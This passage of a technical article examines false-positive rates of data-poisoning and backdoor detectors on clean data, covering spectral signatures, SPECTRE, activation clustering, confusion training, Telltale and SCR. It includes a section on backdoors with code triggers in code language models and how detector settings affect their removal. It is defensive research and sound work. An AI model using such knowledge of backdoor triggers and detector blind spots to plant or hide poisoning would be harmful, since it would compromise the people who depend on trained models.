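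The same arithmetic reproduces the published figures for the other eight attacks on CIFAR-10 to one decimal place. Seven of them used 0.3% poison, and their false-positive rates ranged from 4.2%, when the detector caught all the poison, to 4.5%, when it caught only 1%. The rates differ because each poisoned image caught takes a place in the quota that a clean image would otherwise fill.

The published FPR for the row without poison is 15.0%, although the printed rule gives a quota of zero and an FPR of 0% when there are no poisoned images. The 15.0% matches an expected 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset, but the appendix doesn't state the number. If the tester had expected 150, as in the corner-patch attack, the rate would have been 4.5%.

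A fixed quota flags a larger share of images when classes are small. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the same detector flagged 39.1% of the unpoisoned images. The training set has 39,211 images in 43 classes, an average of about 912 per class. At the 1% poisoning rate that Qi and colleagues used for several attacks on this dataset, the quota is 588 images per class, more than half of an average class. The cap therefore reduces the number flagged in many classes, but the published FPR under those attacks was still about 38%.

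### Why the standard deviation is zero

Qi and colleagues report the standard deviation over their three runs beside each mean. For spectral signatures on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it is 0 because the quota made the detector flag 7,500 images in every run. Any scoring rule with the same quota would have produced that zero, including one that assigned scores at random. The zero is therefore not evidence that spectral signatures is more stable than activation clustering, which had a standard deviation of 1.0 points in the same row.

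The zero standard deviation therefore doesn't show whether the three runs flagged the same images. Two runs that each picked 750 images at random from every class would share about 1,125 of their 7,500 images, while two runs that agreed completely would share all 7,500. Both pairs would have an FPR of 15.0% and a standard deviation of zero. To tell them apart, a tester has to save the flagged images from each run and measure their overlap, as a later section explains.

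Images that the detector flags with every seed are consistently unusual in some way, and a person can inspect them for wrong labels or odd photographs. If the flagged images change from run to run, most of the flags depend on the particular network, and inspecting one run's flagged set would reveal little about the data.

### When two directions nearly tie

Tran and colleagues published data that suggest how the flagged set might change with the seed. They measured the three largest singular values for two classes, with and without their poisoned images. These values indicate how widely the activations spread along each of the three leading directions.

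| Images | Largest | Second | Third | Largest ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 | 1.07 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 | 1.34 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 | 1.14 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 | 1.83 |

Poison increases the largest value far more than the others, as the lemma predicts, so one direction clearly dominates. Among the clean birds, the largest value is only 7% above the second, so two directions nearly tie, and the scores depend entirely on which one comes first.

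A small change in the activations can turn the leading direction a long way when the gap is small. Suppose the variances along two directions are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and retraining introduces a small covariance $\delta$ between them. The new direction of greatest variance then lies at an angle $\theta$ to the old one, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\delta}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

If the table's ratios are ratios of variances, $\lambda_2$ is scaled to 1, and $\delta$ is 0.05, the gap for the clean birds is 0.07 and the direction turns by about 27 degrees. For the birds with poisoned planes, the gap is 0.34 and the same disturbance turns the direction by about 8 degrees. If the clean class followed a bell curve in both directions, a turn of 27 degrees would replace roughly a third of the 750 flagged images without changing the number flagged.

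The paper describes the figures in one place as singular values of the covariance matrix and in another as singular values of the centred activations. If the second description is right, the variances are the squares of these figures, the gap for clean birds is about 15%, and the turn is about 17 degrees. That gap is still much smaller than the one in the poisoned class.

Two networks trained from different starting weights don't share a set of axes, so their leading directions can only be compared by how the images spread along them. In one network, the direction of greatest spread might run from birds in flight to birds on the ground, and in another, from close-ups to distant shots. If both kinds of variation are about equally strong in both networks, a small difference in training could decide which one determines the scores. An image that is extreme in both respects would probably keep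 its flag, but an image that is extreme in only one could lose it.

This is inferred from the figures, not measured. The clean rows cover only two classes, and they probably come from networks that had already learned the backdoor, with the poisoned images left out of the calculation. Adding the poisoned planes moved the birds' mean activation vector by about 6 units, and that vector is about 79 units long. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree that closely. Training clean control networks with different seeds might show wider gaps, or gaps that vary a lot between classes.

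### SPECTRE changes the scores and keeps the quota

The detector also fails when the poison doesn't lie along the direction of greatest spread. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changed one pixel in each of 125 training images. Before any defence, the backdoor worked on 63% of test images carrying the trigger. After the detector removed its quota and they retrained the network, it worked on 83%. The detector had removed clean images and left most of the poison behind.

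Their explanation is that clean images vary far more in some directions than in others. A modest shift caused by poison can disappear beneath a larger natural variation, such as differences in pose. SPECTRE tries to cancel the natural variation first:

1. Project the class's activations onto their $k$ leading directions. The activations have 4,096 numbers per image, and a class of 5,000 images is too small for a reliable estimate of how that many numbers vary together.
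2. Estimate the mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ of the clean images with a method designed to tolerate a minority of corrupted points.
3. Whiten the data, replacing each row $h$ with $\tilde{h} = \hat{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(h - \hat{\mu})$. Clean images should now vary equally in all directions, so any direction with extra variance may contain poison.
4. Score each image with a formula that takes several directions into account, and remove the $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ highest scores, where $\varepsilon n$ is the expected number of poisoned images.

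The formula in step 4 is the quantum entropy (QUE) score. If $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ the identity matrix, then

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left( \frac{\alpha\,(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert \tilde{\Sigma} \rVert_2 - 1} \right)$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, every direction counts equally, and the score is proportional to the image's squared distance from the centre. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the leading direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, filtering with this setting left none of them in the data, while filtering by the leading direction alone left 118.

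SPECTRE improves detection by a large margin. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero against the attack with 125 poisoned images, and did about as well against most of the other attacks in the paper. But all of these tests used poisoned data, and several of SPECTRE's steps behave differently on clean data.

Dividing by $\lVert \tilde{\Sigma} \rVert_2 - 1$ rescales the extra variance so that the leading direction always receives the full weight. With $\alpha = 4$, that direction counts $e^4$, or about 55, times as much as one with no extra variance, whether it has 50 times the normal variance or 1.02 times. In a clean class, a tiny amount of extra variance left by imperfect whitening could therefore dominate the scores. If many directions have similar amounts left, however, they receive similar weights and the score is close to a plain distance, which might make the flagged set less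 sensitive to the seed than the set flagged by spectral signatures. A clean control with several seeds would show which happens.

SPECTRE also has to choose $k$, because no fixed value worked against every attack. It tries many values, removes the quota for each, whitens the whole class again using the remaining images, and keeps the value that gives the highest average score, on the assumption that a high average indicates the removed images were poison. In a clean class, the same search selects the $k$ that makes the class look most poisoned.

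SPECTRE finds the target class by running the same search on every class and returning the one with the highest average score. This step identified the right class for every attack that had worked on more than a third of the trigger images. But it always returns a class, because it compares the classes only with one another and has no minimum score. On clean CIFAR-10 with 500 expected poisoned images, SPECTRE would flag 750 images in one class, an FPR of 1.5% and a run-level false-alarm rate of 100%. The training seed could change both the class it selects and the images it flags.

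Qi and colleagues ran SPECTRE with a different rule, which removes the quota from the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores. On CIFAR-10 that is five classes, so the clean-data FPR should be half the rate for spectral signatures. Their published rate matches this at 7.5%, again with a standard deviation of zero. SPECTRE can thus have a clean-data FPR of 1.5% or 7.5%, depending on how many classes the tester allows it to clean.

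### Whether the settings suit other kinds of data

The settings that Tran and colleagues chose for small photographs have spread to other fields. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines how well those settings suit networks trained on source code, where the trigger can be a piece of code that never runs.

Le and colleagues varied the number of leading directions used to score programs (from 1 to 50), the network that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). They tested the resulting 28 configurations against nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. After each removal, they retrained the network and measured how often the backdoor still worked. The 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on high-end GPUs.

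In two thirds of the attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best, and the best configuration lowered the backdoor's success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. With one trigger at 5% poisoning, the backdoor still worked every time after the standard defence, but only 4.3% of the time after the best one. No configuration was best against every attack. Earlier studies had chosen settings by the share of poisoned programs that the detector caught, but that share was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived retraining.

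Le and colleagues' results are good evidence against copying settings from one kind of data to another, but they don't help a defender choose a setting that is safe on clean data, because configurations were judged by the success of known attacks and a clean dataset has no attack to measure. Le and colleagues also argue that a defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate, so they replace the expected amount of poison with a removal percentage. This setting is easier to interpret because on clean data it equals the FPR, 10% or 15%, whichever network or number of directions the defender picks. Avoiding false positives altogether would require a score threshold that a clean class can pass with no images removed.

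The number of directions can still affect which clean examples the detector flags. A score that combines the two leading directions equally does not depend on their order. This would help with the clean birds in Tran and colleagues' table, whose second value is 15% above the third. It would help much less with the cats, whose second and third values differ by less than 2%, so a small change in training could replace one of the two directions with a different one.

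## Running a clean control, and what published ones found

A clean control should differ from an attack test in only one way: nobody has added poison to the data. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep the architecture, training recipe, detector settings, trusted images and code from the attack tests.
2. Load the original dataset and check that no code has changed its labels or class sizes.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights.
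4. Run the detector on every class. Save the list of flagged images and the numbers behind each decision, such as the minority share of each class.
5. Retrain from scratch on the images that remain, and measure accuracy overall and for each class. Retrain on the full dataset with the same code for comparison.
6. Go back to step 3 with a new seed.

Rerunning only the detector on one saved network is much faster, but it misses all differences between networks. Qi and colleagues timed a full run of spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, including training, at 77 minutes on one graphics card. Ten clean runs would take about 13 hours, plus retraining time.

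The clean control has to use the same training recipe as the original run because the recipe changes the shape of the activations. Qi and colleagues trained ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Under an attack designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones, the activations of the two groups separated much more clearly in ResNet18 than in a network with 270,000 parameters. Random cropping and flipping of the images can also sharpen the separation. A control that uses a smaller network or fewer passes therefore measures the false-positive rate of a different detector.

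*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption that poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate clusters, and that every other class forms a single homogeneous cluster. A clean control tests the second part of this assumption, whereas attack papers mostly examine the first.

### Faults that make a false-positive rate misleading

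A common fault is to set a detector's quota from the true number of poisoned images. Yang and colleagues state that they gave SPECTRE both that number and the identity of the target class. This makes sense as a generous test of a rival method, but it can't be repeated on clean data, where there is no target class and the quota is zero.

Many papers omit the clean control. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in spiking neural networks, which pass timed pulses between neurons instead of continuous numbers. They ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on the target class of poisoned datasets, but report no result for either detector on unpoisoned data. They had already trained clean networks for every dataset and architecture to measure how much the attack reduced accuracy, so running the two detectors on those networks would have added little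 work.

The same study shows how subsampling the clean images can change the false-positive rate. Riaño and colleagues kept all 592 poisoned images of one digit but at most 3,000 clean ones, so poison made up 16.5% of the pool, compared with 10% of the full class. They disclose this, and they set the spectral quota from the pool's true poison rate, which gives 888 images. If the detector catches all the poison, the other 296 flagged images are 9.9% of the 3,000 clean images in the pool, but would be only 5.6% of the 5,331 in the full class.

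Subsampling the clean images can also make a detector look better than it is. If a detector flags 1% of clean images whatever the size of the pool, a smaller pool produces fewer false positives, and precision goes up. The poisoned cluster also becomes a larger share of the class, which may make it easier to find.

A tester can also tune a detector's settings on the attack. Tran and colleagues, for example, reported results for spectral signatures at the layer where the method removed the most poisoned images, which nobody can determine from clean data. Tuning on known attacks isn't wrong in itself, but the tester should fix the settings before running the clean control, because adjusting them afterwards to lower the false-positive rate may also lower detection.

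### Three clean runs on photographs and traffic signs

Qi and colleagues ran clean controls for several detectors with the same network and code, so their results are a useful reference point. They trained ResNet18 three times in each setting. This table gives the average share of clean images that each detector flagged, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the network's accuracy after retraining on the remaining images. All figures are percentages.

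| Detector | CIFAR-10 flagged | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB flagged | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.1 | none | 97.0 |
| Activation clustering | 3.5 (1.0) | 91.6 | 7.1 (1.1) | 95.3 |
| SCAn | 2.4 (0.6) | 92.8 | 2.1 (1.3) | 96.5 |
| Confusion training | 2.2 (0.6) | 92.2 | 3.3 (1.1) | 96.3 |
| SPECTRE | 7.5 (0) | 92.0 | 3.1 (0.1) | 95.9 |
| STRIP | 10.3 (0.2) | 92.8 | 11.0 (0.4) | 96.2 |
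| Spectral signatures | 15.0 (0) | 91.3 | 39.1 (0) | 94.8 |

Some of these rates simply reflect how the detectors were configured. The spectral column and SPECTRE's 7.5% follow from the quota of images each method is set to flag. STRIP blends each image with many clean ones and flags it if the network's prediction hardly changes, because a trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever image it is blended with. Qi and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to allow a 10% false-positive rate, so its 10.3% mainly confirms that the threshold worked as intended.

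Qi and colleagues list SCAn's cut-off as $e$, about 2.7, whereas Tang and colleagues, who designed SCAn, used $e^2$, about 7.4. If the lower value isn't a misprint, it would have made SCAn more likely to flag clean classes, and 2.4% may overstate its false-positive rate at the original cut-off.

The paper doesn't list individual runs, but its standard deviations imply that activation clustering, SCAn and confusion training each flagged images in all three clean CIFAR-10 runs. Activation clustering, for example, flagged an average of 3.5% of images, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. If it had flagged nothing in one run, the standard deviation would have been at least 2.5 points. In Tamang's control, which used a different network, activation clustering flagged images with only two of five seeds.

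Qi and colleagues used a 35% size guard, so one class can add at most 3.5 points to the false-positive rate. The average rate was 3.5% and the runs differed, so at least one run must have exceeded 3.5% and flagged clusters in two or more classes.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Qi and colleagues also ran activation clustering under eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, three times each, and the standard deviation of its false-positive rate ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points. The standard deviation of 1.0 points on clean data could easily have been several times larger with another three seeds.

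A clean control on one dataset is of little use for predicting a detector's false-positive rate on another. Qi and colleagues also tested a ready-made classifier that checks an image's frequencies for signs of tampering and never trains on the suspect data. It flagged 0.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 34.4% of clean traffic signs. The standard deviation was zero on both datasets because the seed could not affect the classifier's output, so consistent results across seeds do not imply a low false-positive rate.

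### How confusion training works

Confusion training is the method that Qi and colleagues propose. It tries to make a network forget what ordinary images look like while it keeps the backdoor. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way, and then continues training on two kinds of batch at once. One comes from the suspect data with its own labels. The other comes from a small set of trusted images, to which the defender gives random wrong labels and changes them at every step so that the network can't memorise them. The combined loss is

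$$\ell = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{trusted}}}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 20$, the wrongly labelled images carry 95% of the weight. Training on them ruins the network's ability to recognise cats or trucks, but none of them contains a trigger, so the network still links the trigger to the target class. The detector then flags images whose dataset label the network still predicts.

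The full method repeats this for six rounds. After each round it keeps the images with the lowest loss and trains the next network on those, which should concentrate the poison. In the last round only 1% of the dataset remains, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. The method then splits each class into the images that the network still labels as the dataset does and the rest, and flags images only in classes where the two groups look clearly different.

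On clean data there is no poison, so the rounds concentrate the images that are easiest to fit. The last network learns those 500 images first and might then recognise similar ones. This would explain some of the false positives, though Qi and colleagues don't test it.

Confusion training's false-positive rate depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. The 2.2% in the table comes from 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method flagged 12.5% of clean CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues explain that a smaller set represents clean data less well, so the network keeps fitting many clean images.

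Qi and colleagues also ran the method on two larger clean datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it flagged 0.1% of images and accuracy stayed at 67.5%. On Ember, a collection of features from harmless and malicious programs, it flagged 4.0%, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. They suggest that clean ImageNet images are harder for the network to memorise because the dataset is larger and the task more complicated.

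### Why removing 3.5% of images can cost as much as removing 15%

Activation clustering removed 3.5% of clean CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Spectral signatures removed more than four times as many images, but accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, so the number of images flagged is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

A plausible cause is how the removed images are spread across classes. Spectral signatures removes 750 images from every class, so each class keeps 85% of its images. Activation clustering removes up to 35% of the images in one or two classes. Because it removes them as a cluster, they may include most of the examples of one kind of object, and the retrained network may misclassify that kind. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class.

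The rest of the table fits it fairly well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 0.5 to 0.9 points for each 1% of images removed by the detectors that flag images only in suspicious classes (activation clustering, SCAn and confusion training). It falls by 0.1 to 0.2 points with STRIP and spectral signatures, which remove images from all classes, and by about 0.3 with SPECTRE, which removes them from half the classes. On the traffic signs, the drop is 0.2 to 0.25 points for the detectors that single out classes and less than 0.1 for STRIP and spectral signatures, though SPECTRE has the largest drop there, at about 0.35.

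But some of the loss probably has nothing to do with false positives. SCAn's false-positive rate was 0.0% under four attacks that Qi and colleagues call Blend, Dynamic, ISSBA and WaNet, yet accuracy after retraining was 0.3 to 0.5 points below the undefended network's. Removing poisoned images should not lower accuracy, so something else may have differed between the first training and the retraining. Subtracting half a point from every detector's loss leaves the same broad pattern, but it makes the smaller losses in the table hard to interpret. Step 5 therefore includes an extra retraining on the full dataset.

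Concentration in a few classes may not explain everything either. If 3.5% of the test images resemble the ones that activation clustering removed, the retrained network would have to make new errors on about 70% of them to lose 2.5 points of accuracy. That's a lot for a network that still has most of the class to learn from. Removing a third of a class might also make the network less likely to predict that class for any image, which would spread the errors more widely.

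Yang and colleagues used a control on poisoned data that could help separate these causes. From each class, they removed as many images as their detector had flagged, but chose them at random. On clean data, the same test would show how much of the loss comes from the number of images removed from each class and how much from which images are removed.

Their results also show why overall accuracy is not enough. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks on the full clean data and on data cleaned by their detector, by random removal, and by perfect removal of the poison. Overall accuracy ranged only from 94.6% to 95.0%, but accuracy on the target class ranged from 92.6% to 95.3%. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a 3-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.3 points.

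### The case for tolerating false positives

Qi and colleagues argue that a defender with plenty of data can do without some of it. They cite their test with 250 trusted images, in which confusion training discarded 21.4% of the clean images under an attack called Adap-Blend, yet the retrained network still classified 91.7% of test images correctly. Accuracy stayed above 91% in all twelve settings, including the one without poison, and the backdoor rarely worked after retraining. They also cite research on dataset pruning, which has found that networks can stay accurate when many training images are removed.

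The comparison between the two sizes of trusted set supports them. On clean data, shrinking the trusted set from 2,000 images to 250 raised the number of discarded images from about 1,100 (2.2%) to just over 6,000 (12.5%), but accuracy after retraining fell only from 92.2% to 92.1%.

However, 92.1% is two points below the undefended 94.1%, so the network makes about a third more mistakes than it would have without the defense, on data that contained no attack. That loss is worthwhile only when a backdoor is present, so the value of the defense depends on how often defenders receive poisoned data. Pruning research is also a weak precedent, because pruning methods choose which images to drop so as to preserve accuracy. A poisoning detector drops whatever looks unusual, which may include the only examples of a rare kind of object.

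Besides reducing accuracy, false positives can harm the people who supplied the data. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues considered companies that buy training data from many contributors and resell it. If a detector flags a large part of a clean dataset, the company may wrongly accuse honest contributors of an attack. Retraining on the remaining images can recover most of the accuracy, but it won't settle that dispute. A high false-positive rate is therefore easier to accept when a program discards images automatically than when a person investigates the flags.

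### Telltale

Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, uses no trusted images and analyzes the training loss instead of activations. After each pass through the data, it records the loss for every training image, a measure of how wrong the network is about that image. Poisoned and clean images produce somewhat different loss curves. Telltale keeps the part of each curve after training has settled, compresses it with a small network, and converts it into frequencies with a Fourier transform. It then looks for outliers with DBSCAN, the clustering method that Guo and colleagues also use.

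One paper's clean control on CIFAR-10 compared Telltale with two other detectors. Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620. Confusion training flagged 6.59%. ASSET, which uses trusted images to push the losses of clean and poisoned images apart, flagged 37.02%. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or any measure of spread, so it's impossible to tell how much these figures would change with another seed.

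An attack test can greatly understate a detector's false-positive rate on clean data, as it did for ASSET. Against Narcissus, an attack that poisons only 0.05% of the images and leaves their labels unchanged, ASSET caught 90.7% of the poison and flagged 1.46% of clean images. With no poison in the data, its false-positive rate was about 25 times higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the increase to ASSET's assumption that the dataset contains poison.

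They also tried k-means with two clusters in place of DBSCAN. It found 97% of the poisoned images but flagged 51% of the dataset when the data was clean, which is what an even split of one homogeneous group would produce. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by merging similar points, found all the poisoned images but flagged 43% of the clean data. Without the clean control, either method might have seemed a reasonable choice.

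Telltale's abstract states that the false-positive rate was no higher than 0.61% in all evaluations, but the body of the paper reports higher rates of 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10, 0.75% on ImageNet and 1.97% under an adaptive attack. These rates are still low, but the clean CIFAR-10 rate is about seven times the 0.17% measured against an ordinary corner-patch attack, so the attack result underestimates the rate on clean data.

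Gao and colleagues write that Qi and colleagues did not explicitly test confusion training on clean data, but the table above includes that test. Gao and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 6.59%, while Qi and colleagues found 2.2%. The size of the trusted set could explain the difference, since 6.59% falls between Qi and colleagues' results with 2,000 and 250 trusted images, but Gao and colleagues don't give the size they used. They call 6.59% negligible, although it amounts to about 3,300 wrongly flagged photographs.

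### SCR

SCR, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, returns to activations. It estimates what each image's activations would look like if the image were clean, and examines the difference. For image $i$ with activations $h_i$, it builds a substitute by mixing the activations $h_j^r$ of trusted images from the same class:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

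SCR chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each image to bring the substitute as close as possible to the original, with a small penalty on large weights. The remainder $r_i$ should be small for a clean image and contain the trigger's effect for a poisoned one. For each class, SCR then estimates whether a group of images has remainders pointing in the same direction, and how large that shared shift is. SCR treats a class as suspicious only if its shift exceeds the median across classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation. Within a suspicious class, SCR flags the images that lie far along the shared direction.

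SCR flagged nothing on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), just as on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues state that they ran every setting ten times, but they don't give a separate count for the clean control, and they omit the variance because it was small. For a detector that usually flags nothing and occasionally flags part of a class, the share of runs with an alarm would be more informative than the variance.

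Ten clean runs on a dataset without an alarm would be limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because a detector that raises an alarm in 10% of clean runs would still raise none in ten runs about a third of the time.

SCR's clean result depends almost entirely on the comparison between classes. When Yang and colleagues removed that step and examined images in every class, the average false-positive rate on poisoned datasets rose from 1.96% to 47% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.23% to 63% on Tiny ImageNet. The threshold for individual images was supposed to flag about 1% of clean ones. It fails because SCR chooses the direction using the same images it then scores, so even accidental patterns in a clean class produce high scores. If a clean class crossed the threshold for the comparison between classes, SCR could therefore flag a large part of it.

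Yang and colleagues ran their eight rival detectors only on poisoned data. SCAn's average false-positive rate in their CIFAR-10 tests was 0.00%, compared with 2.4% in Qi and colleagues' clean control.

This table collects the clean CIFAR-10 results for the newer detectors and for confusion training, the only one that two groups tested.

| Detector | Tested by | Trusted images | Runs | Clean images flagged |
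|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | Qi and colleagues | 2,000 | 3 | 2.2% |
| Confusion training | Qi and colleagues | 250 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Confusion training | Gao and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 6.59% |
| ASSET | Gao and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 37.02% |
| Telltale | Gao and colleagues | 0 | not stated | 1.24% |
| SCR | Yang and colleagues | 300 | 10 per setting | 0% |

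Telltale, SCR and confusion training each did best in tests run by their own developers (Qi and colleagues, in the case of confusion training). Self-testing isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, but confusion training's false-positive rate tripled when a rival group tested it.

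## A worked example: five training seeds on clean CIFAR-10

Most published clean controls report an average and at most a standard deviation. Tamang's September 2026 study reports the number of flagged images for each training seed, so readers can infer what the detector probably did. The false positives were a side finding, as Tamang was testing whether combining spectral signatures with activation clustering finds poison in medical images better than either method alone. The study used two datasets, four poisoning rates (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%) and five seeds per combination, so ten of the forty runs were clean controls.

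### The network and the detector

The network is small, with one convolution followed by three residual blocks, each of which adds its input back to its output. The last block has 128 channels. The network averages each channel over the whole image and classifies it from those 128 averages. Tamang trained the network for ten passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, in batches of 64, without random cropping or flipping. It reached 77.9% test accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, well below the 94.1% that Qi and colleagues got from ResNet18.

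The detector uses the output of the last block before the averaging. For a CIFAR-10 image, the 8,192 activations form an 8-by-8 grid with 128 numbers at each position. They include information about where things are in the picture, which the network discards before it makes a prediction. Chen and colleagues clustered the activations of the last hidden layer, which in this network would be the 128 averages.

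Tamang sorts the images by their dataset label before the usual PCA, k-means and 35% size guard. Tamang applies the same procedure to the medical dataset, PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training (1,214 normal and 3,494 showing pneumonia).

### What the clean runs flagged

Activation clustering flagged images in clean CIFAR-10 with two of the five seeds, but flagged none in clean PneumoniaMNIST with any seed. The last two columns of this table, calculated from Tamang's counts, show how large the minority clusters would be if the flags came from one class or from two.

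| CIFAR-10 seed | Images flagged | FPR | Minority share if one class | Average minority share if two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 3.46% | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 1,499 | 3.00% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | none at or below 35% | none at or below 35% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | none at or below 35% | none at or below 35% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | none at or below 35% | none at or below 35% |

Tamang found these counts with a diagnostic script that compared each run's saved flags with the record of which images were poisoned. The main table of detection results doesn't show them because it gives only the true-positive rate for clustering, and that rate is undefined on clean data. The mean FPR over the five runs, 1.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, also hides the pattern, since no run had a rate near 1.3%.

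Test accuracy did not show when the detector would be unreliable either. Across the five clean runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on PneumoniaMNIST, yet the detector's results varied more on CIFAR-10. In one PneumoniaMNIST run with 10% poisoning, the network's final accuracy was only 46.8%, but clustering still caught at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run at that poisoning rate and flagged no clean ones.

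Adding spectral signatures did not remove the false alarms. Tamang's fused score for an image is half its spectral rank within its class (scaled from 0 to 1), plus 0.5 if clustering flagged it. Flagged images therefore score at least 0.5, and all others at most 0.5. With seed 0, the 1,731 flagged images take the top places in the ranking. With seed 2, the top places are spread evenly over the ten classes. An analyst working down the list would inspect quite different images for the two seeds, although the dataset is the same.

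Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. This rule can flag at most about 500 images per CIFAR-10 class. It still flagged images with seeds 0 and 1 but not with the other three, so the run-level false-alarm rate stayed at two in five.

### Tamang's tentative explanation

Tamang does not know why two of the five runs produced false positives and leaves the question to future work. Tamang suggests that some seeds may lead the network to form groups in its activations that are unrelated to poisoning, such as near-duplicate images or visual subclasses within a broad label. K-means might then sometimes split a class along one of these groups, and the smaller side might fall under the size guard. Tamang still treats the result as a practical problem, since a security team could see a 3% false-alarm rate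 on clean data purely because of the seed.

CIFAR-10 classes do contain subclasses. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) used the 50 most common keywords in each class to build a balanced new test set. But the photographs and their keywords were the same in all five of Tamang's runs, so subclasses alone cannot explain why the runs differed. The networks must also have arranged the same photographs differently.

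Chen and colleagues offer an idea that could fill this gap. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the network's activations separated the three digits much less clearly than they separated poison from clean images. They suspect this is because the shared label never required the network to learn the difference. By the same reasoning, CIFAR-10 training doesn't reward a network for either separating sedans from SUVs or mixing them. How far apart they end up is a by-product of training, so it is likely to depend on the seed.

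### Did one class cause each false alarm?

What follows is inference from the published totals, since Tamang does not break them down by class.

Both totals are below 1,750, the most images the detector can flag in one CIFAR-10 class under a 35% guard, so each could have come from a single class. If so, the class split 34.6/65.4 with seed 0, just inside the guard. With another 20 images in the smaller cluster, the detector would have flagged nothing, as with seeds 2, 3 and 4. With seed 1, the smaller cluster would have needed another 252 images, or 5% of the class, for the same to happen.

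K-means always splits a class, so with seeds 2, 3 and 4 the smaller cluster in each of the ten classes must have been above the guard, with between 1,751 and 2,500 images. A class that split 36/64 and one that split 50/50 both count as zero flagged images. The three runs with no flagged images may have contained classes with much the same subgroups as the runs with flagged images, in slightly larger clusters.

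Two or more smaller clusters could also produce the same totals. With seed 0, for example, 900 images could come from one class and 831 from another. The best argument against this is that none of the ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined had a minority share below 30%. Two CIFAR-10 classes at 30% would give 3,000 flagged images, more than either total. If clean CIFAR-10 classes split as those ten did, each alarm came from exactly one class. This argument is fairly weak, because eight of the ten classes came from handwritten digits and film reviews, and Chen and colleagues compressed the activations with ICA instead of PCA.

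A defender should respond differently to these two cases. A single class at 34.6% is borderline, since a small change in the guard would decide whether it counts. Two classes at about 17% would be much harder to dismiss, because a minority cluster of that size looks like a typical poisoned class, and lowering the guard a little would not stop them from being flagged.

### How to settle the question

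The stricter rule can flag only about 500 images per class, so if it flagged clearly more than that for seed 0 or seed 1, at least two classes were involved. A smaller count could come from one class or several.

Counting the saved flags by class label would show whether seeds 0 and 1 flagged the same class. If they flagged different classes, the two flagged sets would not overlap. If they flagged the same class and the two clusters were independent, about 519 images would appear in both sets by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the same images form a natural subgroup in both networks.

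The detector records a zero for every image in a class that it leaves alone, so you can't tell from the saved flags how close those classes came to the guard. A tester can find their minority shares by rerunning the detector with the guard at 50%. The smaller of two clusters can never hold more than half of a class, so the detector will then flag every minority cluster, and the tester can count the images in each.

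The 50 shares would help to choose between two explanations of the false alarms. If Tamang's explanation is right, most classes should split nearly evenly, and one or two should differ clearly from the rest in seeds 0 and 1. If the seed only slightly shifts shares that are already close to the guard, many classes should lie between 35% and 40%, including some in the runs with no flags.

Tamang released the pipeline as an open-source tool, aegis-scan, and names the exact version of the code behind the results. The network is small, so repeating the clean runs should take little compute. Even if seed 0 flagged nothing when rerun on a different machine, the 50 shares would be just as useful.

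### The attack runs gave no hint of the problem

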